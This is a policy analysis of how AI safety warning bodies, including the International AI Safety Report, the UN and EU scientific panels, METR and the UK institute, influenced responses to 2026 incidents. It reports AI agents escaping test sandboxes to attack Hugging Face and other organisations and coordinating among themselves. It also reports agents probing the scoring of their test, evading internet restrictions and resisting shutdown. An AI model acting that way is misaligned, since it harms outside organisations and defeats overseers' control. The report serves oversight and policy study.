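| International AI Safety Report | Review research on the risks of general-purpose AI | More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio | None of its own | A long report, roughly once a year |
| UN scientific panel | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects for all governments | 40 experts, appointed by the General Assembly | None of its own | An annual report and shorter briefs |
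| EU scientific panel | Advise the regulators who enforce the EU's AI Act | 60 experts, appointed by the European Commission | Only through the Commission | Advice and "qualified alerts" |
| Evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR | Test models for dangerous abilities | Their own staff | By agreement with companies | Test results, published or private |

### Two reports for every government

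Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it could go wrong, but leaves policy recommendations to governments. Its second full edition came out in February 2026.

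That probably makes it easier for governments with very different policies to support the project. It also means that the report gives ministers no specific action to take, even if they agree with all of it. Ministers discussed the new edition with Bengio, and several speakers called for international cooperation, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*. One asked what the first and second steps would be and who would take them. That discussion counts as attention, the lowest of the four levels of effect. No government is known to have restricted a model because of the report.

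The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held its first meeting soon after the AI Impact Summit in India in February. Guterres told the panel, "The world is looking to you for clarity" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Its central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also said that governments need scientific evidence to make good rules, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. According to Rudaw, the panel also found that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them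 down, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control.

The UN panel works more like the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board than like a WHO emergency committee. Its report covers seven broad areas, from security to education and culture. The report was not triggered by a particular event, and no government has to reply to it. The next annual report is due for a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The panel also plans short briefs on fast-moving issues. These briefs may be better suited to warning than annual reports, since companies can release several generations of models in a year.

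Ten days after the UN report appeared, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems. (An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out multi-step tasks, often by operating other software.) The break-in doesn't show that the warning was ignored. Nobody could have done much in ten days, and engineers can't use a general warning about losing control of AI to find a security flaw in a particular test environment.

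### The EU panel and the evaluators

The European Commission appointed the EU's panel on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission says members serve for two years in a personal capacity, and no more than three can come from any one country. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on catastrophic risk, chairs the panel. Most members are academics, and all have signed a declaration of confidentiality.

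Bengio is also a member of this panel, which is unsurprising given that he is one of the world's most cited computer scientists. Because of this overlap, and because the three bodies read much of the same research, a sceptical official could reasonably treat similar warnings from them as fewer than three independent opinions.

Evaluators are different because they test the models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government but isn't a regulator. Companies give it access voluntarily, sometimes before they release a model. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Irish Times (2026) reported that METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and quoted its head, Beth Barnes, as saying, "I am an expert telling you, you should freak out." Her remark is much blunter than anything in the international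 reports but, like them, includes no advice on what a minister should do.

Test results can be more specific. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, published by The Next Web in September 2026, describes the British institute's tests of an early version of OpenAI's newest model. With its cyber safeguards turned off, the model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, all inside a simulation. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3%. This warning is informative because it specifies a model, a behaviour and a rate. But the institute published it on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. It may well have told the company earlier, in which case the most useful part of the warning was private.

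When access is voluntary, a company can refuse it or set conditions that exclude awkward tests. The AI Act reduces this problem in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said before August that complying with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would become mandatory that month (reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). But the right belongs to the Commission, so a panel member who suspects that a model is dangerous can't independently demand to test it.

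### How a qualified alert works

Of the four kinds of body, only the EU panel has a formal warning procedure with its own article in a law. The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning about a particular general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 90* gives the legal text on alerts, and Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act cover what the Commission may do next.

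1. The panel must have "reason to suspect" one of two things. Either a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or it meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.
2. The panel sets out its reasons in writing. The alert must give a point of contact at the company, the relevant facts, the reasons for the alert and any other information the panel thinks relevant. Members may include information they gathered on their own initiative.
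3. The Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, and may then use its powers to assess the matter.
4. Under Article 91, the Commission may require the company to provide documents and other information.
5. Under Article 92, it may evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or in order to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint outside experts to do this.
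6. Under Article 93, it may tell the company to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk. It may also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

Article 90 allows the Commission to act on an alert but doesn't require it to, so the Commission can stop at any point after receiving one. The article also doesn't require it to explain a decision to do nothing, whereas recipients of a recommendation from the European Systemic Risk Board must explain inaction.

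Companies have less freedom once the Commission does act. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, they can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for ignoring an information request or giving a misleading answer. A company with €40 billion in sales could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

The alert has some advantages over the warnings in earlier cases. It requires only suspicion, unlike a famine classification, and it goes directly to an office with legal powers, unlike the UN genocide adviser's notes.

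An alert has less legal effect than it appears to, because the Commission can request information without one. It does give officials the experts' reasons, and ignoring those reasons would be embarrassing if the alert later became public. But the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

### No known alert by December 2026

The rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission's full enforcement powers began only a year later. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models in the meantime. But the Commission didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could have sent an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

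There is no public sign that the panel had issued a qualified alert by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to 23 November in some detail and doesn't mention one. A confidential alert is possible, but the Commission has been keen to publicise its first enforcement actions, so it would be surprising if it had kept quiet about the first use of this power.

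The panel hasn't necessarily failed, because a formal alert would have given the Commission little new information. The best-known dangerous incidents of the summer were already public, and the Commission was already asking about them.

### Warnings, incidents and responses in 2026

The table lists the main events in order. A "prompt" is what the published accounts connect with an event, which isn't always its cause.

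| Date in 2026 | Event | Apparent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| February | Second full International AI Safety Report | Regular publication |
| 1 June | Commission appoints the EU panel | The AI Act |
| 1 July | UN panel publishes its preliminary report | The coming Geneva dialogue |
| 6–7 July | Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva | Planned in advance, with the UN report as a starting point |
| 16–20 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack, and OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | Incident |
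| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations | Incident |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | Incident |
| 29 August | AI Office sends its first information requests | New legal powers, probably also the incidents |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces pauses in some testing and training | Incidents |
| 23 September | Heads of OpenAI and Anthropic brief the UN Security Council | Unclear |
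| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses more work on its most capable models | Incidents |
| 28 September | News that OpenAI has shelved a new model | The company's own tests |
| 29 September | Voluntary White House accord | Unclear |
| 9 October | Special meeting of the EU panel | Incidents |
| 6 November | AI Office questions OpenAI and Anthropic again | Incidents, with questions from the EU panel |
| November | EU leaders discuss AI in Dublin | Rapid progress in AI, with the incidents in the background |
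| 4 December | News that formal EU probes are planned | Incidents |

The EU panel's contribution to the November questions is the clearest sign that one of these bodies affected a practical response. The UN report gave diplomats in Geneva a shared document to discuss, but the meeting would have taken place without it.

### The agents that got out

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) says they were looking for the answers to the test, but METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files,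 and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. A misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet, and three Claude models then breached real organisations.

Both cases suggest that companies may not notice right away when a test becomes an attack. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the firms sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office. She said they had done so, but she still lacked an overall picture.

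This is a failure of detection, the first step in the chain from danger to outcome. Diplomats in Darfur could at least see burned villages in satellite images, but the only good records of an AI company's internal tests are usually the company's own. METR could count the messages between agents only because it was able to investigate the incident afterwards.

Evaluators can also cause the harm they are trying to prevent. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that when Virkkunen addressed the EU panel on 9 October, she listed loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent model evaluators. More outside testing would therefore reduce risk only if the testers have secure environments.

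### Why the companies paused

The companies took the strongest actions of the summer. On 18 August OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported the pause along with the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

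In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering all other training, evaluation and use in which its most capable models were given tools. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something that had already gone wrong.

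The exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits during internal tests. The warning OpenAI responded to came from inside the company.

None of these accounts credits the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel, the EU panel or the British institute. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack can't easily explain the first pause either, because METR published it eight days after OpenAI's announcement, though OpenAI could have seen some of the findings earlier.

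Outside warners may have had more influence than the public record shows. Companies choose what to tell the public, and a firm may prefer to say that it found a problem itself. An evaluator that privately persuades a company to fix a model before release will leave little trace. Outsiders also helped develop the methods that companies now use. In 2023, for example, METR promoted the idea that developers should decide in advance which dangerous abilities would make them stop until they had better safeguards. If OpenAI's internal tests are partly based on that work, METR deserves some credit for the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, though nobody can say how much.

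The companies could also act alone, pausing their own models without a treaty, a vote or another country's consent. But they bore the cost of waiting, and they could end most of these pauses whenever they judged their safeguards good enough.

### New York and Washington

On 23 September the heads of two companies that build AI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of the technology, the Associated Press reported. The Council's attention is hard to get, as the UN's genocide advisers know. In this case two company heads got it, and there is no evidence that the UN's own scientific panel had prompted the meeting.

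AI executives know their systems better than any outsider does, and a warning about their own product is more credible than an advertisement for it. But they also have an interest in which rules governments adopt, because a rule that a large company can easily afford might ruin a smaller competitor. Diplomats therefore have a reason to hear from independent experts as well as executives.

Six days later, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police", according to the Associated Press. The accord changed stated policy, and it may lead to action if the auditors get real access. The incidents and the executives' calls for caution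 are more likely to have prompted it than any scientific report, though the published evidence doesn't settle this.

Trump also rejected binding limits. According to Axios, he said in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On the day of the accord he promised never to "stifle" the technology. His main reason is competition. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* notes that he has made American dominance in AI central to his policy and accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

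Virkkunen draws the opposite conclusion from the same competition. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*, she argues that companies now compete so fiercely that they may release products without enough testing. She expects governments that oppose regulation to change their minds quickly.

Both could be partly right. A country that slows all its companies may lose its lead to one that doesn't, and companies in a race have a reason to skip tests. Trump's argument is a fairly strong objection to halting training across the industry. It is a weak objection to a small, specific response, such as fixing one company's test environment, because a rival gains very little when an American firm stops its agents from hacking other people's systems.

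AI companies and the governments that host them expect large gains from continuing to develop AI, whereas nobody benefited from the mudflow at Armero, so in this respect the AI cases look more like a housing boom.

### Brussels

The EU had the strongest legal powers but was slow to use them in public. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quoted an association of small European technology firms that said Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "has been silence." The complaint came on 30 July, three days before the Commission's main enforcement powers took effect, so it was slightly premature.

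The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Virkkunen said about ten firms with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, received questions about safety. A second set of requests concerned copyright and training data. Virkkunen put the number of recipients at about 20, while the briefing on Mondaq puts it at more than 30.

News reports often present the safety requests as a reaction to the attacks, but other details suggest more ordinary reasons. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) says that the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI systems out of human control had carried out several cyberattacks. However, the requests went to many companies and also covered copyright, which had nothing to do with rogue agents. The timing also fits an office that had received its powers on 2 August and wanted to start using them.

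The incidents probably affected what the AI Office asked. Its questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Citing Euronews, she adds that both companies had already voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

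The link is much clearer for the second round. On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission says the panel contributed questions to these requests after its special meeting on 9 October. The meeting covered loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The question about monitoring fits this account well. But the Commission had called the meeting, and the incidents were its main subject. The panel seems to have helped the AI Office ask better questions, but it didn't alert officials to a danger they had missed.

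Punto Informatico goes further and says the AI Office sent its requests on security, outside evaluation and monitoring on the panel's advice. The office sent requests on those subjects in August, six weeks before the special meeting. The panel could have advised it at the first regular meeting, held by early August, but no published account of such advice supports the claim.

### Whether the law covers a test

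The Commission may lack the power to punish the companies for what happened. Lawyers quoted in press reports argue that the AI Act doesn't cover research or models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the office wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market.

A warning is most useful while a model is still in the laboratory, when a company can change it without taking anything away from customers. If the official is right, the law does not yet apply at that stage. The panel might send a well-reasoned alert about a model in testing, and the Commission might have to wait until the model escapes or goes on sale before acting. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. No court has yet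 ruled on either argument.

The AI Office also has limited staff. Before its new powers began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety. They have to assess replies from about ten of the world's most advanced developers, some of which employ thousands of people. The panel's sixty experts add knowledge, but most have other jobs.

EU leaders held their first summit discussion of AI in Dublin in November. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, had written to them that AI was developing so fast that they needed to discuss it (The Indian Express' *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit*). The leaders heard from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity, and from the head of the French AI company Mistral. They agreed to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, and much of what the Commission reported afterwards was about investment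 (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The existence of those powers may be the best argument that earlier warnings mattered. The EU wrote its rules on systemic risk before any AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but after researchers had begun warning publicly that companies could lose control of advanced systems. The incidents then gave officials a reason to use the rules. It is hard to test how much the warnings contributed, because lawmakers were also reacting to the sudden popularity of ChatGPT and to lobbying from several directions. But anyone who studied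 only the months after July 2026 would credit only the incidents and miss any warning that had helped put the law in place.

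## What the record implies for AI warning bodies

Volcanologists at Pinatubo, famine analysts in Somalia and central bankers in the EU all warned about dangers that had struck many times before. Nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe, so lessons from those cases may not apply to the new AI bodies.

### Does the evidence transfer?

The most obvious thing AI warning bodies lack is a base rate. Colombia's geologists could estimate how often earthquakes like those at Ruiz accompany large eruptions because they had records from other volcanoes. In September 2026, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI's risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", and said experts still disagree about the extrapolations (AFP, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*).

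The cost-loss rule still gives some guidance when nobody knows the probability. Suppose two responses would each avoid a loss of $100 billion. One costs $50 million, so it's worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.05%. The other costs $10 billion, so it's worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%. If experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 20%, they should all support the first response, but they'll disagree about the second and have no base rate to settle it. A missing base rate is therefore a much stronger objection to a long halt than to a small precaution.

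The incidents of 2026 may fill part of the gap. Complete answers to the AI Office's questions about them would give a first rough estimate of how often escapes happen, but not of how likely an escape is to end in catastrophe.

Another difference is that companies, as well as states, have to act. The closest earlier case is the US transport investigators, who often persuade airlines and manufacturers to act, but usually after a crash. AI companies also acted mostly after something had gone wrong.

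AI also changes faster than most of the earlier dangers. The European Systemic Risk Board warned Austria about mortgages in 2016 and followed up with a recommendation five years later. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of new models that METR has published since March 2023, about one every three months. The EU's scientific panel, appointed in June, was still deciding the scope of its first projects in late November, according to the European Commission. By the time the panel finishes a project, companies may have replaced the models it studied.

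AI evaluators often need a developer's permission, much as an aid agency needs the army's permission to survey a camp in Sudan. Companies took part in 12 of METR's 15 evaluations, and the other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR disclosed both conditions at the top of the post.

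Finally, rivalry discourages restraint. A company that pauses may lose customers to a competitor, whereas a donor that paid early for food in Somalia lost nothing to other donors. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A short pause by every American company would therefore probably not put China ahead, but a company that paused alone would have more to fear from its American competitors.

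AI warning bodies have some advantages over the earlier ones. Companies from two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so an AI warning body has to convince far fewer people than the WHO does when it issues an alert. Some of those companies have asked for outside checks, unlike the militias in the atrocity cases. Many responses to an AI warning are also easy to reverse. OpenAI could restart its training after two weeks, whereas hundreds of people died of disease in the evacuation camps around Pinatubo. However, nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

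We can probably learn more from the earlier cases about how recipients will respond to AI warnings than about how to measure AI risk. An AI executive or a minister can fear being blamed for a false alarm, just as officials in Colombia did. But Pinatubo's alert scale relied on knowledge of how volcanoes behave before they erupt, and nobody has comparable knowledge of AI.

### How the AI bodies score

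The table scores five bodies on six conditions drawn from the earlier cases. Several of the scores are matters of judgment.

| Body | Named recipient | Agreed trigger | Duty to reply | Cheap first action | Independent access | Funding independent of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Partly, all governments at once | No | No | No, it avoids recommendations | No | Yes |
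| UN scientific panel | Partly, all governments at once | No | No | No | No | Probably |
| EU scientific panel | Yes, the AI Office | Partly, a computing threshold but none for risk | No | Yes, an information request | No, only through the Commission | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Partly, companies and British ministers | None published | No | Yes, fixing a specific fault | No, companies must agree | Yes |
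| METR, inside Anthropic | Yes, Anthropic | None published | None known | Yes, fixing a specific fault | Partly, broad but revocable | Partly |

The Pinatubo team would have scored "yes" on every criterion except the duty to reply. No AI body scores nearly as well, and none has a clear "yes" for both a named recipient and independent access.

METR takes no payment for its assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. It also seeks donations, and METR (2025) said each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. This creates less of a conflict of interest than charging the companies it evaluates, but losing the free access would still hurt METR.

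### Thresholds that trigger a response

In September 2026, 22 countries declared at the UN that AI must stay under human control. The same day, Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to a call for an international institution that would, among other tasks, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

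Pinatubo and asteroid 2024 YR4 support this idea fairly well, provided the first response is cheap. In both cases people had agreed on what an alert meant before they needed one. Neither case supports a threshold that would halt a whole industry. A meeting of states would guarantee attention but not action, as would the automatic trigger that the Genocide Prevention Task Force proposed for the United States.

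Choosing the threshold would be difficult. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, and an earlier model did so in 6.3%. The earlier model would have exceeded a 5% threshold but not a 10% one, and nobody has the data to say which threshold is better.

Thresholds can also fail in two ways that famine analysts know well. Donors to Somalia in 2011 waited for a famine declaration, and a government could likewise wait when an AI model scores just below the threshold. The measurements behind a threshold may also be poor. Armies keep survey teams out of starving towns, and an AI model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

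### Reporting dangerous capabilities to government

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a clearinghouse for reports of AI abilities that could cause serious harm but might also help defenders. Whoever finds such an ability would report it to a coordinator, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. The coordinator would pass important reports to the US agencies and companies able to respond, so that they have as much time as possible to act.

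The closest precedent is governments' duty to tell WHO about dangerous outbreaks, which shows that countries can agree to require reports. The main weakness is that reporting can harm the country that does it. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, other governments responded with travel bans. An AI company that expects a report to delay its product has a similar reason to stay quiet, or to avoid running tests that could reveal a danger.

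Protecting companies that report promptly would help, though the protection shouldn't cover the harm itself. Employees need protection too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three people in the autumn of 2026, and that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

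A coordinator could also hold up warnings. UN peacekeeping officials received Dallaire's cable about Rwanda and kept it within their own department. The clearinghouse would work better if each report went to at least two recipients, so that no single office could suppress it. The record supports a duty to report as a way to detect dangers earlier, but gives little reason to expect a report alone to produce a response.

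### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

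The best argument for this is that the Hugging Face attack happened during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught it. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, had an interest in saying this because it was trying to become an embedded evaluator. But it's hard to see how a test just before release could have stopped an attack that began during an earlier test.

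Anthropic began the arrangement with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants outsiders to see the material and publish their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report,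 needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo will send six people for four months to study whether models could subvert their developers without anyone noticing. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. It may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

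The companies gave up some control only after negotiation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Reuters story, OpenAI had also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face attack, though the researchers said their main conclusions remained. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation.

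Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. He also quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms. The right to publish without a veto answers part of his criticism, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement.

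The number of staff is a problem as well. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have resident teams of supervisors, with rotating staff and decades of experience. More staff still wouldn't give METR the legal powers of a bank supervisor. METR can only publish, whereas the German and Dutch authorities in the housing cases could make banks hold more capital.

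Meyer and his co-authors found that officials listen more to people they already know and trust. Similarly, because METR is close to the companies, Anthropic's engineers may take its criticism more seriously than the same criticism from a stranger. But that closeness also gives outsiders less reason to be reassured when METR finds nothing wrong.

The earlier cases strongly support using embedded evaluators to detect danger. The UN misread the war in Darfur when it had almost nobody there, while the team at Pinatubo had instruments on the mountain and forecast the eruption. The evidence that embedded evaluators would get a response is much weaker, because the Yale lab's excellent information didn't save El Fasher. Apollo Research itself warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the work "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions.

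A law could help by requiring AI laboratories to give outside evaluators access. Hungary has presented proposals that include placing such evaluators in laboratories that develop advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. If an EU law required this, a company could no longer remove the evaluators after a bad report.

### A duty to answer alerts

The European Commission does not have to act on a qualified alert or explain why it hasn't. EU lawmakers could copy the European Systemic Risk Board's "act or explain" rule and require the Commission to answer in writing within, say, 30 days, with trade secrets removed from the public version. Ferguson's "duty to consider" atrocity warnings is a similar idea for British ministers.

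There is modest evidence that requiring governments to reply to recommendations changes their decisions. Austria and Germany provide the best support, because both acted soon after a recommendation that required a reply, though the requirement may not have been the reason. Denmark mostly used its replies to explain why it wouldn't act. There is stronger evidence that requiring a reply gives outsiders an argument they can check.

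The duty to reply publicly might make the panel more cautious. WHO's advisers held back an Ebola declaration partly because they feared how governments would respond, and AI experts might hesitate to send an alert that forces a public reply about a named company. The AI Office also has few specialists, so a stream of weak alerts would take them away from enforcement. Lawmakers could limit weak alerts by requiring a majority of the panel to support an alert before the deadline applies.

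Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have sent EU leaders an open letter. Uuk reports that they want the Commission to follow its information requests with every step the law allows, up to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to verify the computing power and test results that companies report, since the strictest rules currently depend on these self-reports. Verification would strengthen all four proposals, because a threshold or a duty to report achieves little if a company can misstate its results undetected.

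### Do advisory bodies replace action?

Sceptics suspect that governments set up advisory bodies to appear to be acting, and some former insiders said much the same about the UN's genocide office. Gyges makes a similar accusation about AI companies, writing that METR's role at Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

The way the EU chose its scientific panel drew early criticism. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, complained that member states had pressed the Commission to accept national quotas. The rules called for at least one expert from each member state and reserved 48 of the 60 seats for people from the EU or four close partners, including Norway. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a specialist in advanced AI. He feared the panel would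 become another group of generalists, and wanted it to include younger researchers and people who had tested models themselves.

The final list looks better than he feared. The European Commission names ten experts from outside Europe's quota, close to the maximum of 12, including Bengio and the American policy researcher Miles Brundage. Malta and Cyprus each have a member, but so do countries with many more candidates, and the panel includes specialists in testing models. There is no public evidence that the quotas have prevented the panel from doing useful work.

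Independence may be a bigger problem. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, is the chief executive of Apollo Research, which now works inside OpenAI while the panel advises the officials investigating OpenAI. This isn't evidence of bias, and the Commission publishes members' declarations of interest. Zenner himself thought such ties acceptable if enough other members had none. Five members, including the chair, are also current or former members of the same Cambridge research centre, according to the university. Governments want people who understand frontier models, and there are few of them, so some overlap is hard to avoid. The panel should still keep members with a direct interest in a company out of decisions about it.

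The sceptics are right that an advisory body can exist for years without changing much. To show that it does harm, they would also need evidence that governments would otherwise have taken stronger action. The EU panel is a poor example of such harm because it advises an office that can fine companies and withdraw their models. The White House accord is a better example because it offers outside evaluation in a country where no federal law requires it. But Trump opposed binding limits before anyone signed the accord, so it may not have displaced any stronger action.

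Defenders reply that governments can't agree on binding rules until they agree on the facts. Guterres made a similar argument when launching the UN panel's first report in July, saying, "We can no longer say we did not know." Officials who have received a clear scientific report do find it harder to claim ignorance. But there is little evidence so far that the panels have led to rules. The 22 countries adopted their declaration on the day the UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack, so the brief had little time to influence them unless their diplomats had seen a draft. When EU ministers called for a global AI safety agreement on 1 December, UA.News linked their statements to new warnings from Anthropic, not to either panel.

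A more modest version of the reply fits the record better. New rules tend to follow disasters, as the changes to the International Health Regulations followed COVID-19, and experts can then influence what the rules contain. The EU panel did something similar on a small scale when it supplied questions about the summer's incidents.

The next opportunity may come from American politics. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The EU has since renewed its push for a global pact. If a pact follows, voters and the incidents will probably deserve more of the credit than any scientific panel, but negotiators will still need a shared account of what the models can do.
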